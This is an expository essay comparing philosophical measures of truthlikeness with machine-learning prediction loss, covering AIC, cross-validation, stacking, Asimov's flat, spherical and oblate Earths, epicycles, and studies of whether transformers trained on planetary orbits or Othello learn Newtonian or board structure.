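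James Joyce, a philosopher who defends measures of this kind, replies that a belief can be better because of the other beliefs it supports. Kepler was wrong that the Earth's orbit is an exact ellipse, but his belief led to more truths than Copernicus's belief in circles did. One of these truths is that the Earth's average distance from the Sun changes with the seasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing a 2019 paper by Oddie, rejects this reply because adding up accuracy over all the answers doesn't rank such theories correctly.

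Oddie also argues that no measure can satisfy two attractive principles at once. Propriety requires that people never expect another set of credences to score better than their own. Proximity requires, roughly, that moving credence to an answer closer to the truth improves the score. The weather example shows how they can conflict. If we scored people by the average closeness of the forecasts to the truth, weighted by their credences, you would expect a score of 0.56 with your credences of 1/3, but 0.67 if you became certain of "hot, rainy and windy". A measure of accuracy shouldn't give a higher expected score to certainty in a forecast you know to be false.

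The ranked probability score, which weather forecasters use, partly solves this problem for questions about a number. It adds up the squared errors in a person's credences that the number is at most 0, at most 1, at most 2, and so on. If there are eight planets, certainty in nine gets a penalty of 1, while certainty in nine billion gets a penalty of nearly nine billion. The score satisfies propriety, but not always proximity. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in six planets and 0.1 in eleven gets a penalty of 1.65. Moving the 0.1 from eleven to six brings it closer to the truth, but raises the penalty to 2, because the person is no longer hedging.

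This may not count against the score, since hedging is often sensible. *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (Mărginean 2026) likewise defends a unified treatment of truthlikeness and accuracy and proposes a way to block Oddie's proof. But credence and closeness are easier to combine if they have separate roles, as in the formula for expected truthlikeness.

### Laws about quantities

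Most scientific laws relate quantities instead of listing features. If $f$ is the true curve and $g$ is a theory's curve, Niiniluoto measures the distance between them with

$$\Delta_p(f, g) = \left(\int |f(x) - g(x)|^p \, dx\right)^{1/p}$$

and defines the theory's closeness to the truth as $1/(1+\Delta_p)$. With $p = 1$, the distance is the area between the curves. A larger $p$ gives more weight to large gaps, and in the limit only the largest gap counts, as it did for the engineer worried about storms.

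The choice of units can change which of two theories we should expect to be closer to the truth, even though it can't change which is closer to a known truth. Suppose one theory is equally likely to be exactly right or to have a largest gap of 3 metres, and another certainly has a largest gap of 1 metre. In metres, their expected closeness is 0.625 and 0.5, so we should expect the first theory to be closer. In kilometres, it is 0.9985 and 0.9990, so we should expect the second to be closer.

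Alfonso García-Lapeña's thesis, *Truthlikeness for deterministic and probabilistic laws*, gives counterexamples to Niiniluoto's definition. Niiniluoto acknowledges that his distance doesn't reflect the mathematical form of a law. Suppose the true law is $y = x$ for values of $x$ from 0 to 8. One theory is $y = x + 1$, which is always too high by 1 but has the correct slope everywhere. Another rounds $x$ to the nearest multiple of 4. Its average error is also 1, but it implies that $y$ stays constant except for occasional jumps. When $p = 1$, both theories are the same distance from the true law, although the first is a much better guide to how $y$ changes. The spherical model of the Earth had the same weakness, since its slopes were useless even though its distances were accurate.

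García-Lapeña proposes combining accuracy with "nomicity", which is roughly how well a theory captures the behaviour that the true law implies. This would separate the line from the staircase, but it requires choosing how much weight to give each factor.

### Laws about probabilities

For laws that give probabilities, such as the law of radioactive decay, Niiniluoto and the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz proposed measuring a theory's distance from the truth by its KL divergence from the true law. One problem is that the divergence is infinite if the theory gives a probability of 0 to something that can happen. If a coin is fair, for example, the theory that it always lands heads is infinitely far from the truth.

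Niiniluoto now uses a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for probabilistic laws that also rule some outcomes out. It compares the true probabilities $p$ and the theory's probabilities $q$ with the average of the two:

$$\frac{1}{2}D\!\left(p \,\Big\|\, \frac{p+q}{2}\right) + \frac{1}{2}D\!\left(q \,\Big\|\, \frac{p+q}{2}\right)$$

With logarithms to base 2, this is at most 1 bit. For the fair coin and the theory that it always lands heads, it is about 0.31 bits. Cevolani and Festa (2021) propose a single measure for both probabilistic and deterministic truths.

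Another problem is that KL divergence doesn't depend on how similar the outcomes are. Suppose a species of bird lays 2 eggs with probability 0.8, 3 eggs with probability 0.1 and 9 eggs with probability 0.1. One theory swaps the probabilities of 2 and 3 eggs, and another swaps those of 2 and 9. Both have a KL divergence of 1.46 nats from the truth. But the true average is 2.8 eggs, and the theories imply averages of 3.5 and 7.7, so the first seems much closer. Niiniluoto therefore proposes new measures that also account for the distances between outcomes.

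This improvement brings back Miller's objection, which KL divergence avoids. KL divergence depends only on the probability of each outcome, so calling an outcome "cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan" instead of "cold, dry and still" makes no difference. If a measure includes distances between outcomes, someone has to choose the features or quantities in which to measure them, and a different choice can change the ranking. Many of the outcomes that scientific theories predict lack an obvious scale like the one for egg counts.

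## Prediction loss as a standard of progress

Every measure of truthlikeness compares a theory with the truth, or with a list of possible truths, and scientists usually have neither. In a talk written up as *Some limitations of reductionism about epistemology*, Ngo asked how likely Darwin's theory of evolution is to be true, and someone in the audience answered 97%. Darwin knew nothing about genetics, so Ngo thought a better answer was "a 97% chance of being something like 97% true". But he admitted that we have no idea how to measure closeness to the truth. Machine learning researchers avoid the problem by comparing a model's predictions with observations.

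### Held-out loss

To compare models, a researcher chooses a loss, fits each model to part of the data (the training data), and scores it on the rest (the held-out data). Suppose a model $m$ predicts an outcome $y$ from a situation $x$, the loss is $\ell$, and $D$ is the process that produces the data. The model's expected loss is

$$R(m) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m(x),\,y)\big]$$

and its average loss on the held-out data is an estimate of this. A new model is progress if it has a lower expected loss than the old one, even if both are false.

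Log loss is the usual choice for models that give probabilities. Like the ranked probability score, it is proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Jewson notes that it is the only proper loss that depends just on the probability given to what happened.

Dr. Bad's theory of gravity is a list of past observations. It has zero loss on the training data but is useless on observations he hasn't seen, so testing it on held-out data reveals the flaw. This test becomes less reliable if researchers keep reusing the same held-out data. If 1,000 people guess the results of 100 fair coin tosses at random, the best of them will probably get about 66 right. A researcher who picked that person would need new tosses to discover that they have no skill.

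### Simplicity and predictive accuracy

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used this approach to explain why scientists should prefer simple theories. They defined a theory's predictive accuracy as how well, on average, it predicts new data after its adjustable parameters have been fitted to old data. A theory with more adjustable parameters can fit the old data more closely, but some of what it fits is noise.

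The statistician Hirotugu Akaike had found a way to estimate predictive accuracy without holding any data out. If a model has $k$ adjustable quantities, and its total log loss after fitting is $L$ nats, the Akaike criterion is

$$\text{AIC} = 2(L + k)$$

and lower is better. In effect, each adjustable quantity costs 1 nat. Suppose one theory holds that a coin is fair, and another that it has some fixed chance of heads, which we estimate from 100 tosses. The fair-coin theory has nothing to adjust, while the other has one adjustable quantity.

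| Heads | Loss of fair coin | Loss of fitted coin | Fitted coin plus 1 | Fitted coin, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| 55 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 69.8 | 69.8 |

The fitted coin has the lower loss on the tosses used to fit it, unless exactly 50 are heads. With the penalty added, it still has the lower loss if there are 60 heads, but not if there are 55.

The last column uses leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes each toss in turn, fits the model to the other 99, and scores it on the one removed. For example, if there are 60 heads and we remove one of them, the fitted chance of heads is 59/99. The last two columns agree to within 0.02 nats. This is an instance of a theorem Mervyn Stone proved in 1977, that with enough data the Akaike criterion and leave-one-out cross-validation are equivalent for models fitted by maximum likelihood. *Using stacking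 to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) cites this theorem.

The penalty is 1 nat because, on average, the fitted value beats the true value by about half a nat on the old data and does worse than it by about half a nat on an equal amount of new data. This reasoning assumes that the truth is in the fitted family or close to it. Leave-one-out cross-validation doesn't need that assumption, so it is safer when every model may be badly wrong.

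A false theory can predict better than a true one. If a coin lands heads 55% of the time, the theory that it is fair is false, and using it adds about 0.005 nats per toss to the expected loss of a predictor who knows the true chance. The theory that the coin has some fixed chance of heads is true, but estimating that chance from $n$ tosses adds about $1/(2n)$ nats on the next toss. The false theory has the lower expected loss until there are about 100 tosses to learn from.

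Forster and Sober also discuss a way to cheat. After seeing 60 heads in 100 tosses, someone could propose the theory that the coin lands heads exactly 60% of the time. This theory has no adjustable parameters, so it receives no penalty, even though the 60% came from the data. The criterion is a fair estimate only if people choose their theories without looking at the data, so it doesn't solve the problem of old evidence.

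### Two ways to combine models

Ngo wants a set of models with low combined loss, rather than a single best model. One way to define combined loss precisely is to use each model only in the domain where it predicts best. Suppose that on the coast, model A gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever weather occurs, and model B gives it 0.5. Inland, A gives 0.5 and B gives 0.9. If half the forecasts are for each region, either model alone has an average loss of 0.40 nats. Using A on the coast and B inland reduces the average to 0.11 nats.

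We have to choose the model before seeing the outcome. Otherwise, someone could combine a forecaster who is always certain of rain with one who is always certain of dry weather, and claim zero loss by crediting whichever was right each day. A rule for choosing between models also has to be fitted, so we should score it on held-out data too.

The other way is to mix the models' predictions using fixed weights. Equal weights give the actual weather a probability of 0.7 in both regions, for a loss of 0.36 nats. This is better than either model alone but much worse than assigning each model to a region. Mixing is more useful when nobody can tell in advance which model will do better, as with the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Fixed weights of 2/3 on the 50% hypothesis and 1/3 on the 80% hypothesis give heads its correct probability of 60%, but Bayesian updating would change these weights.

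### Stacking

Stacking is a method for finding such weights. For each data point $y_i$, a statistician fits every model to the other data and records the probability $p_{k,-i}$ that model $k$ then gives to $y_i$. The stacking weights are the ones that maximise

$$\sum_i \ln \sum_k w_k\, p_{k,-i}$$

subject to the weights being non-negative and summing to 1. David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992, and most early work combined single-number predictions. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions.

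The two hypotheses about the coin have no parameters to fit, so leaving out a toss doesn't change their predictions. If 60 of 100 tosses land heads, the best weights are exactly 2/3 and 1/3. Stacking finds the single mixture that would have best predicted the individual tosses, whereas Bayes' rule uses the probability of all the data if one hypothesis produced the whole sequence.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models are bell curves of the same width centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the data accumulate, Bayes' rule puts all its weight on the model centred on 3, whose KL divergence from the truth is 0.08 nats. The best mixture puts a weight of roughly 0.6 on that model and 0.4 on the one centred on 4, which reduces the divergence to about 0.01. It can't reach zero, because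 a mixture of two of these curves is always wider than either one. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, notes that no weighted average of the models can reproduce a true distribution that isn't itself such an average.

Stacking also handles near-duplicate models better than Bayesian averaging does. With only 15 data points, as Yao and colleagues added more copies of the model centred on 4, Bayesian averaging gave that model more weight and predicted worse, while stacking's predictions stayed the same. However, stacking can divide the weight among the copies in any way, so a model's weight doesn't measure how close it is to the truth. The weight isn't a credence either, since nobody should be one-third confident that the coin lands heads 80% of the time. Stacking is also unstable with very little data. In one simulation, the leave-one-out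 scores were poor when there were fewer than five data points per parameter.

*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) brings the two ways of combining models together by letting the weights depend on the situation. In the weather example, A could get all the weight on the coast and B all of it inland. Weights calculated separately for each region will mostly reflect noise where there are few data points, so the method pulls each region's weights towards the overall average, more strongly where there is less data. Yao and colleagues tried it on a forecast of a US presidential election, where different models can be better in different states.

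*Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) lets the weights on candidate models change over time. In one test where none of the nine candidates was true, the predictions were more variable than when the true model was included, but broadly as good.

### Asimov's three Earths

Isaac Asimov's essay *The Relativity of Wrong* is the best-known defence of degrees of wrongness. A reader had written to him that people in every century think they understand the universe and are always wrong. Asimov replied that people were wrong to think the Earth was flat and wrong to think it was a sphere, but that anyone who thinks these errors are equal is "wronger than both of them put together".

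He compared how far the surface curves away from a straight line over one mile. The distance is 0 inches on a flat Earth and about 8 inches on a sphere. On an oblate Earth, which is slightly flattened at the poles, he put it between 7.973 and 8.027 inches, depending on the place. The correction from flat to spherical was therefore much larger than the correction from spherical to oblate.

We can also score these models on their other predictions. Suppose the flat-Earth model is a disc centred on the North Pole, with the correct distance from the pole to the equator, and the spherical model has a radius of 6,371 km.

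| Quantity | Error of flat disc | Error of sphere | Error of oblate Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the equator | 22,800 km | 45 km | under 1 km |
| Distance from the Earth's centre to sea level | no prediction | up to 14 km | about 0.1 km at most |
| Steepness of a 30° ski slope | 30° | 30° | 30° |

The first row supports Asimov. It also measures how far apart the second-best and third-best models are, which the verisimilitude interpretation of probability couldn't do. The flat disc's error is about 500 times the sphere's.

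All three models tie in the last row, so the sphere is no better than the disc for a skier, although it is accurate enough for an astronomer timing a lunar eclipse. For choosing a ski run, a contour map that treats sea level as flat is better than the disc or either round model, but it would be useless for measuring the equator. On a map of an area 10 km across, treating sea level as flat makes slopes wrong by at most about 0.05°, which no skier would notice.

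### Choosing the data

If the ranking can change this much with the data, expected loss doesn't look like a measure of truth. Ngo acknowledges the difficulty, noting that a model's loss depends heavily on the data used to evaluate it. Suppose model A has an average loss of 0.1 nats on slow objects and 2 nats on fast ones, while model B has a loss of 0.2 nats on both. If the proportion of fast objects is $\lambda$, A is better when

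$$0.1(1-\lambda) + 2\lambda < 0.2$$

which is true if fewer than about 5% of the objects are fast. Neither model changes when someone builds a particle accelerator, but their ranking might.

A practical reply is that anyone who uses a model has some range of situations in mind, and the data come from those situations. This is enough for an engineer, but for a scientist it has the same drawback as Vassend's interpretation of probability, because it makes whether one theory is better than another depend on what somebody wants to do.

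A better reply is to report the losses for each kind of data separately. If one model has a lower loss than another on every kind, it also has a lower average loss, whatever the mix of data. This ranking doesn't depend on anyone's interests, but it leaves some pairs of models unranked. The oblate Earth is at least as good as the sphere in every row of the table, so it is the better model. The contour map and the sphere each predict some kinds of data better than the other does, and perhaps there is no fact about which is closer to the truth.

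Prediction loss is hardest to use as a standard for situations that nobody has data on yet. For two centuries after Newton, the objects people could measure accurately were all slow compared with light. Newton's formula implies that an electron accelerated through a million volts will travel at nearly twice the speed of light, but it actually reaches 94% of the speed of light. A physicist in 1850 could not have discovered this error by holding out data, because the held-out data would have come from the same narrow range of speeds as the training data. Statisticians can sometimes correct for a known change in the mix of situations, but not for situations missing from their data altogether.

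### Epicycles

In Ptolemy's astronomy, the planets go round the Earth. Each planet moves on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger circle. The system predicted planetary positions fairly well, although the epicycles don't exist. An astronomer can match any regular orbit as closely as they like by adding enough circles. A single off-centre circle with constant speed reproduces the orbit of Mars round the Sun to within about 5% of its radius. Adding one epicycle reduces the largest error to about 0.4%, and adding three reduces it to about 0.03%. Each extra circle lowers the prediction loss without giving a truer account of what moves Mars.

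Forster and Sober answer by penalizing a system for each circle, because each adds a radius, a speed and a starting position that may fit noise. In Ptolemy's system, each planet also needs a circle that reproduces the Earth's yearly motion, and the theory doesn't require these circles to agree with one another. Copernicus's system has one Earth with one orbit, so a single set of numbers serves for all the planets. This is a good reason to prefer Copernicus even when both systems fit the old data equally well.

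The penalty for extra adjustable quantities is fixed, while the benefit of a closer fit grows with the amount of data. A hundred extra quantities add a total penalty of 100 nats, which is only 0.0001 nats per observation over a million observations. With enough data from regular orbits, a system with hundreds of epicycles would predict held-out positions extremely well.

One can also test the models on different tasks. Epicycles fitted to Mars cannot predict the path of a newly discovered comet, whereas Newton's theory can predict it from only the comet's position and velocity. Newton's theory also applies to tides and cannonballs. On this view, a model that captures something real should do well on tasks it was not fitted to. Researchers have recently tested a neural network in this way.

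### A network trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a neural network to predict the positions of planets, then tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics. The network was a transformer, the type used in language models, with 109 million adjustable weights. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets.

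Judged by held-out loss, the network was excellent. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues then trained it a little further on a new task, which was to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to

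$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They used a program that searches for a formula to describe the network's answers, and ran it on five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five didn't include distance at all. When they repeated the test with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

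The comparison with the simple method is somewhat unfair to the network. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the network couldn't infer the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by revealing the true force at two points on each test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it failed as well.

A more basic problem is that little in the training data would have led the network to Newton's laws in particular. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed a fixed ellipse. Kepler's earlier laws describe such orbits without referring to forces, and they would have predicted these data just as well as Newton's.

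*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that a network does learn something like Kepler's laws. The original network had received positions as labels for 7,000 separate intervals, and had to learn which intervals were adjacent. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network received, and measured how accurately they could read two kinds of quantity from its internal activity. The scores below are the share of variation explained.

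| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

When given 100 positions of the planet, the network seemed to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have, but when given only two, it seemed to calculate forces. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

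The network that was given more positions also predicted better, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two networks by their loss would therefore have meant choosing Kepler's approach over Newton's. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for the kind of understanding they want. Their evidence is limited, however, because the fact that a quantity can be read from a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it to make predictions.

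In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu replies that there is no single correct model to find when the only task is predicting regular orbits. People can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations, and several models can do equally well on one task. He suggests adding chaotic systems to the training data. Three stars that pull strongly on one another don't follow fixed ellipses, so Kepler's method would fail but Newton's would still work.

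This is a good defence of prediction loss as long as scientists measure the loss on varied data. The defence also makes the standard harder to meet, because a low loss on one task is only weak evidence that a model has captured the structure behind that task.

### Observations and what lies behind them

Ngo's phrase is "low combined loss on the ground truth". In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the recorded outcomes used to score a model, such as the measured positions of a planet, not the forces or particles that produced those outcomes. If two theories make the same predictions for every possible observation, they have the same loss on any data, even if at most one is true.

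Newton, for example, believed in absolute space, so for him there was a fact about whether the solar system as a whole is at rest or drifting at 10 km per second. His laws predict exactly the same observations in both cases. Most physicists now reject absolute rest, but held-out loss doesn't give them a reason to. Neither does Forster and Sober's argument for simplicity, because they value simplicity as a guide to predictive accuracy, and the two versions of Newton's theory are equally accurate.

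Ngo thinks that the success of scientific theories across many different phenomena shows that they describe the structure of reality, so low loss has to be evidence of truth for him rather than a definition of it. He therefore can't easily accept the reply some philosophers would give, that if no observation could ever separate two theories, there is nothing left to disagree about.

An experiment with the board game Othello shows how this evidence can mislead and how to improve it. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and the networks' top predictions were almost always legal. When the researchers trained one network further to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the legal moves on its reconstructed board frequently matched those on the real one. It had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves, which was all its original loss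 rewarded. The networks that did best on tests of tracking the real board also tended to do better on new tasks, such as deciding which player had more pieces.

So performance on new tasks can reveal more about structure than loss on the original task. But Vafa and colleagues could run these tests only because they already knew the rules of Othello and the law of gravity. They acknowledge that anyone using their method must specify the structure to look for. Researchers testing whether a network has found an unknown law can't train it on the correct forces.

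### Finding new models

Ngo's complaint that Bayesianism doesn't explain how to find new theories also applies to prediction loss. With only the 50% and 80% hypotheses, stacking can reach 60% by mixing them. But if a coin lands heads 30% of the time, stacking can do no better than 50% until somebody proposes a hypothesis with a lower number.

Machine learning researchers can reply that they rarely choose from a short list of models. To train a network, they start with random weights and repeatedly adjust them to lower the loss. The model that predicted the orbits in Vafa and colleagues' experiment came from this process, and nobody had written it down beforehand. Loss can therefore guide a search as well as rank its results. Bayes' rule can do both only if the prior already covers everything the search might find.

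People still set the limits of the search. When Liu and colleagues reduced the number of past positions their network could use, it switched from Kepler's approach to Newton's. They tried two positions because they knew that Newton's laws don't require more. If they had chosen the number by loss alone, they would have increased it.

Another option is to have one system propose models and another use prediction loss to determine how much to rely on each. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) does this with statistical models written by a language model. There is no reason to expect any of them to be true, so it uses stacking, which weights them by how well they predict held-out data.

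Researchers can at least use prediction loss to tell when they need a new idea, by comparing it with the error that their measurements alone would cause. Posterior predictive checks can serve the same purpose. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew roughly how accurate their observations of Mercury were, and the difference between its predicted and observed orbits was too large for measurement error to explain.
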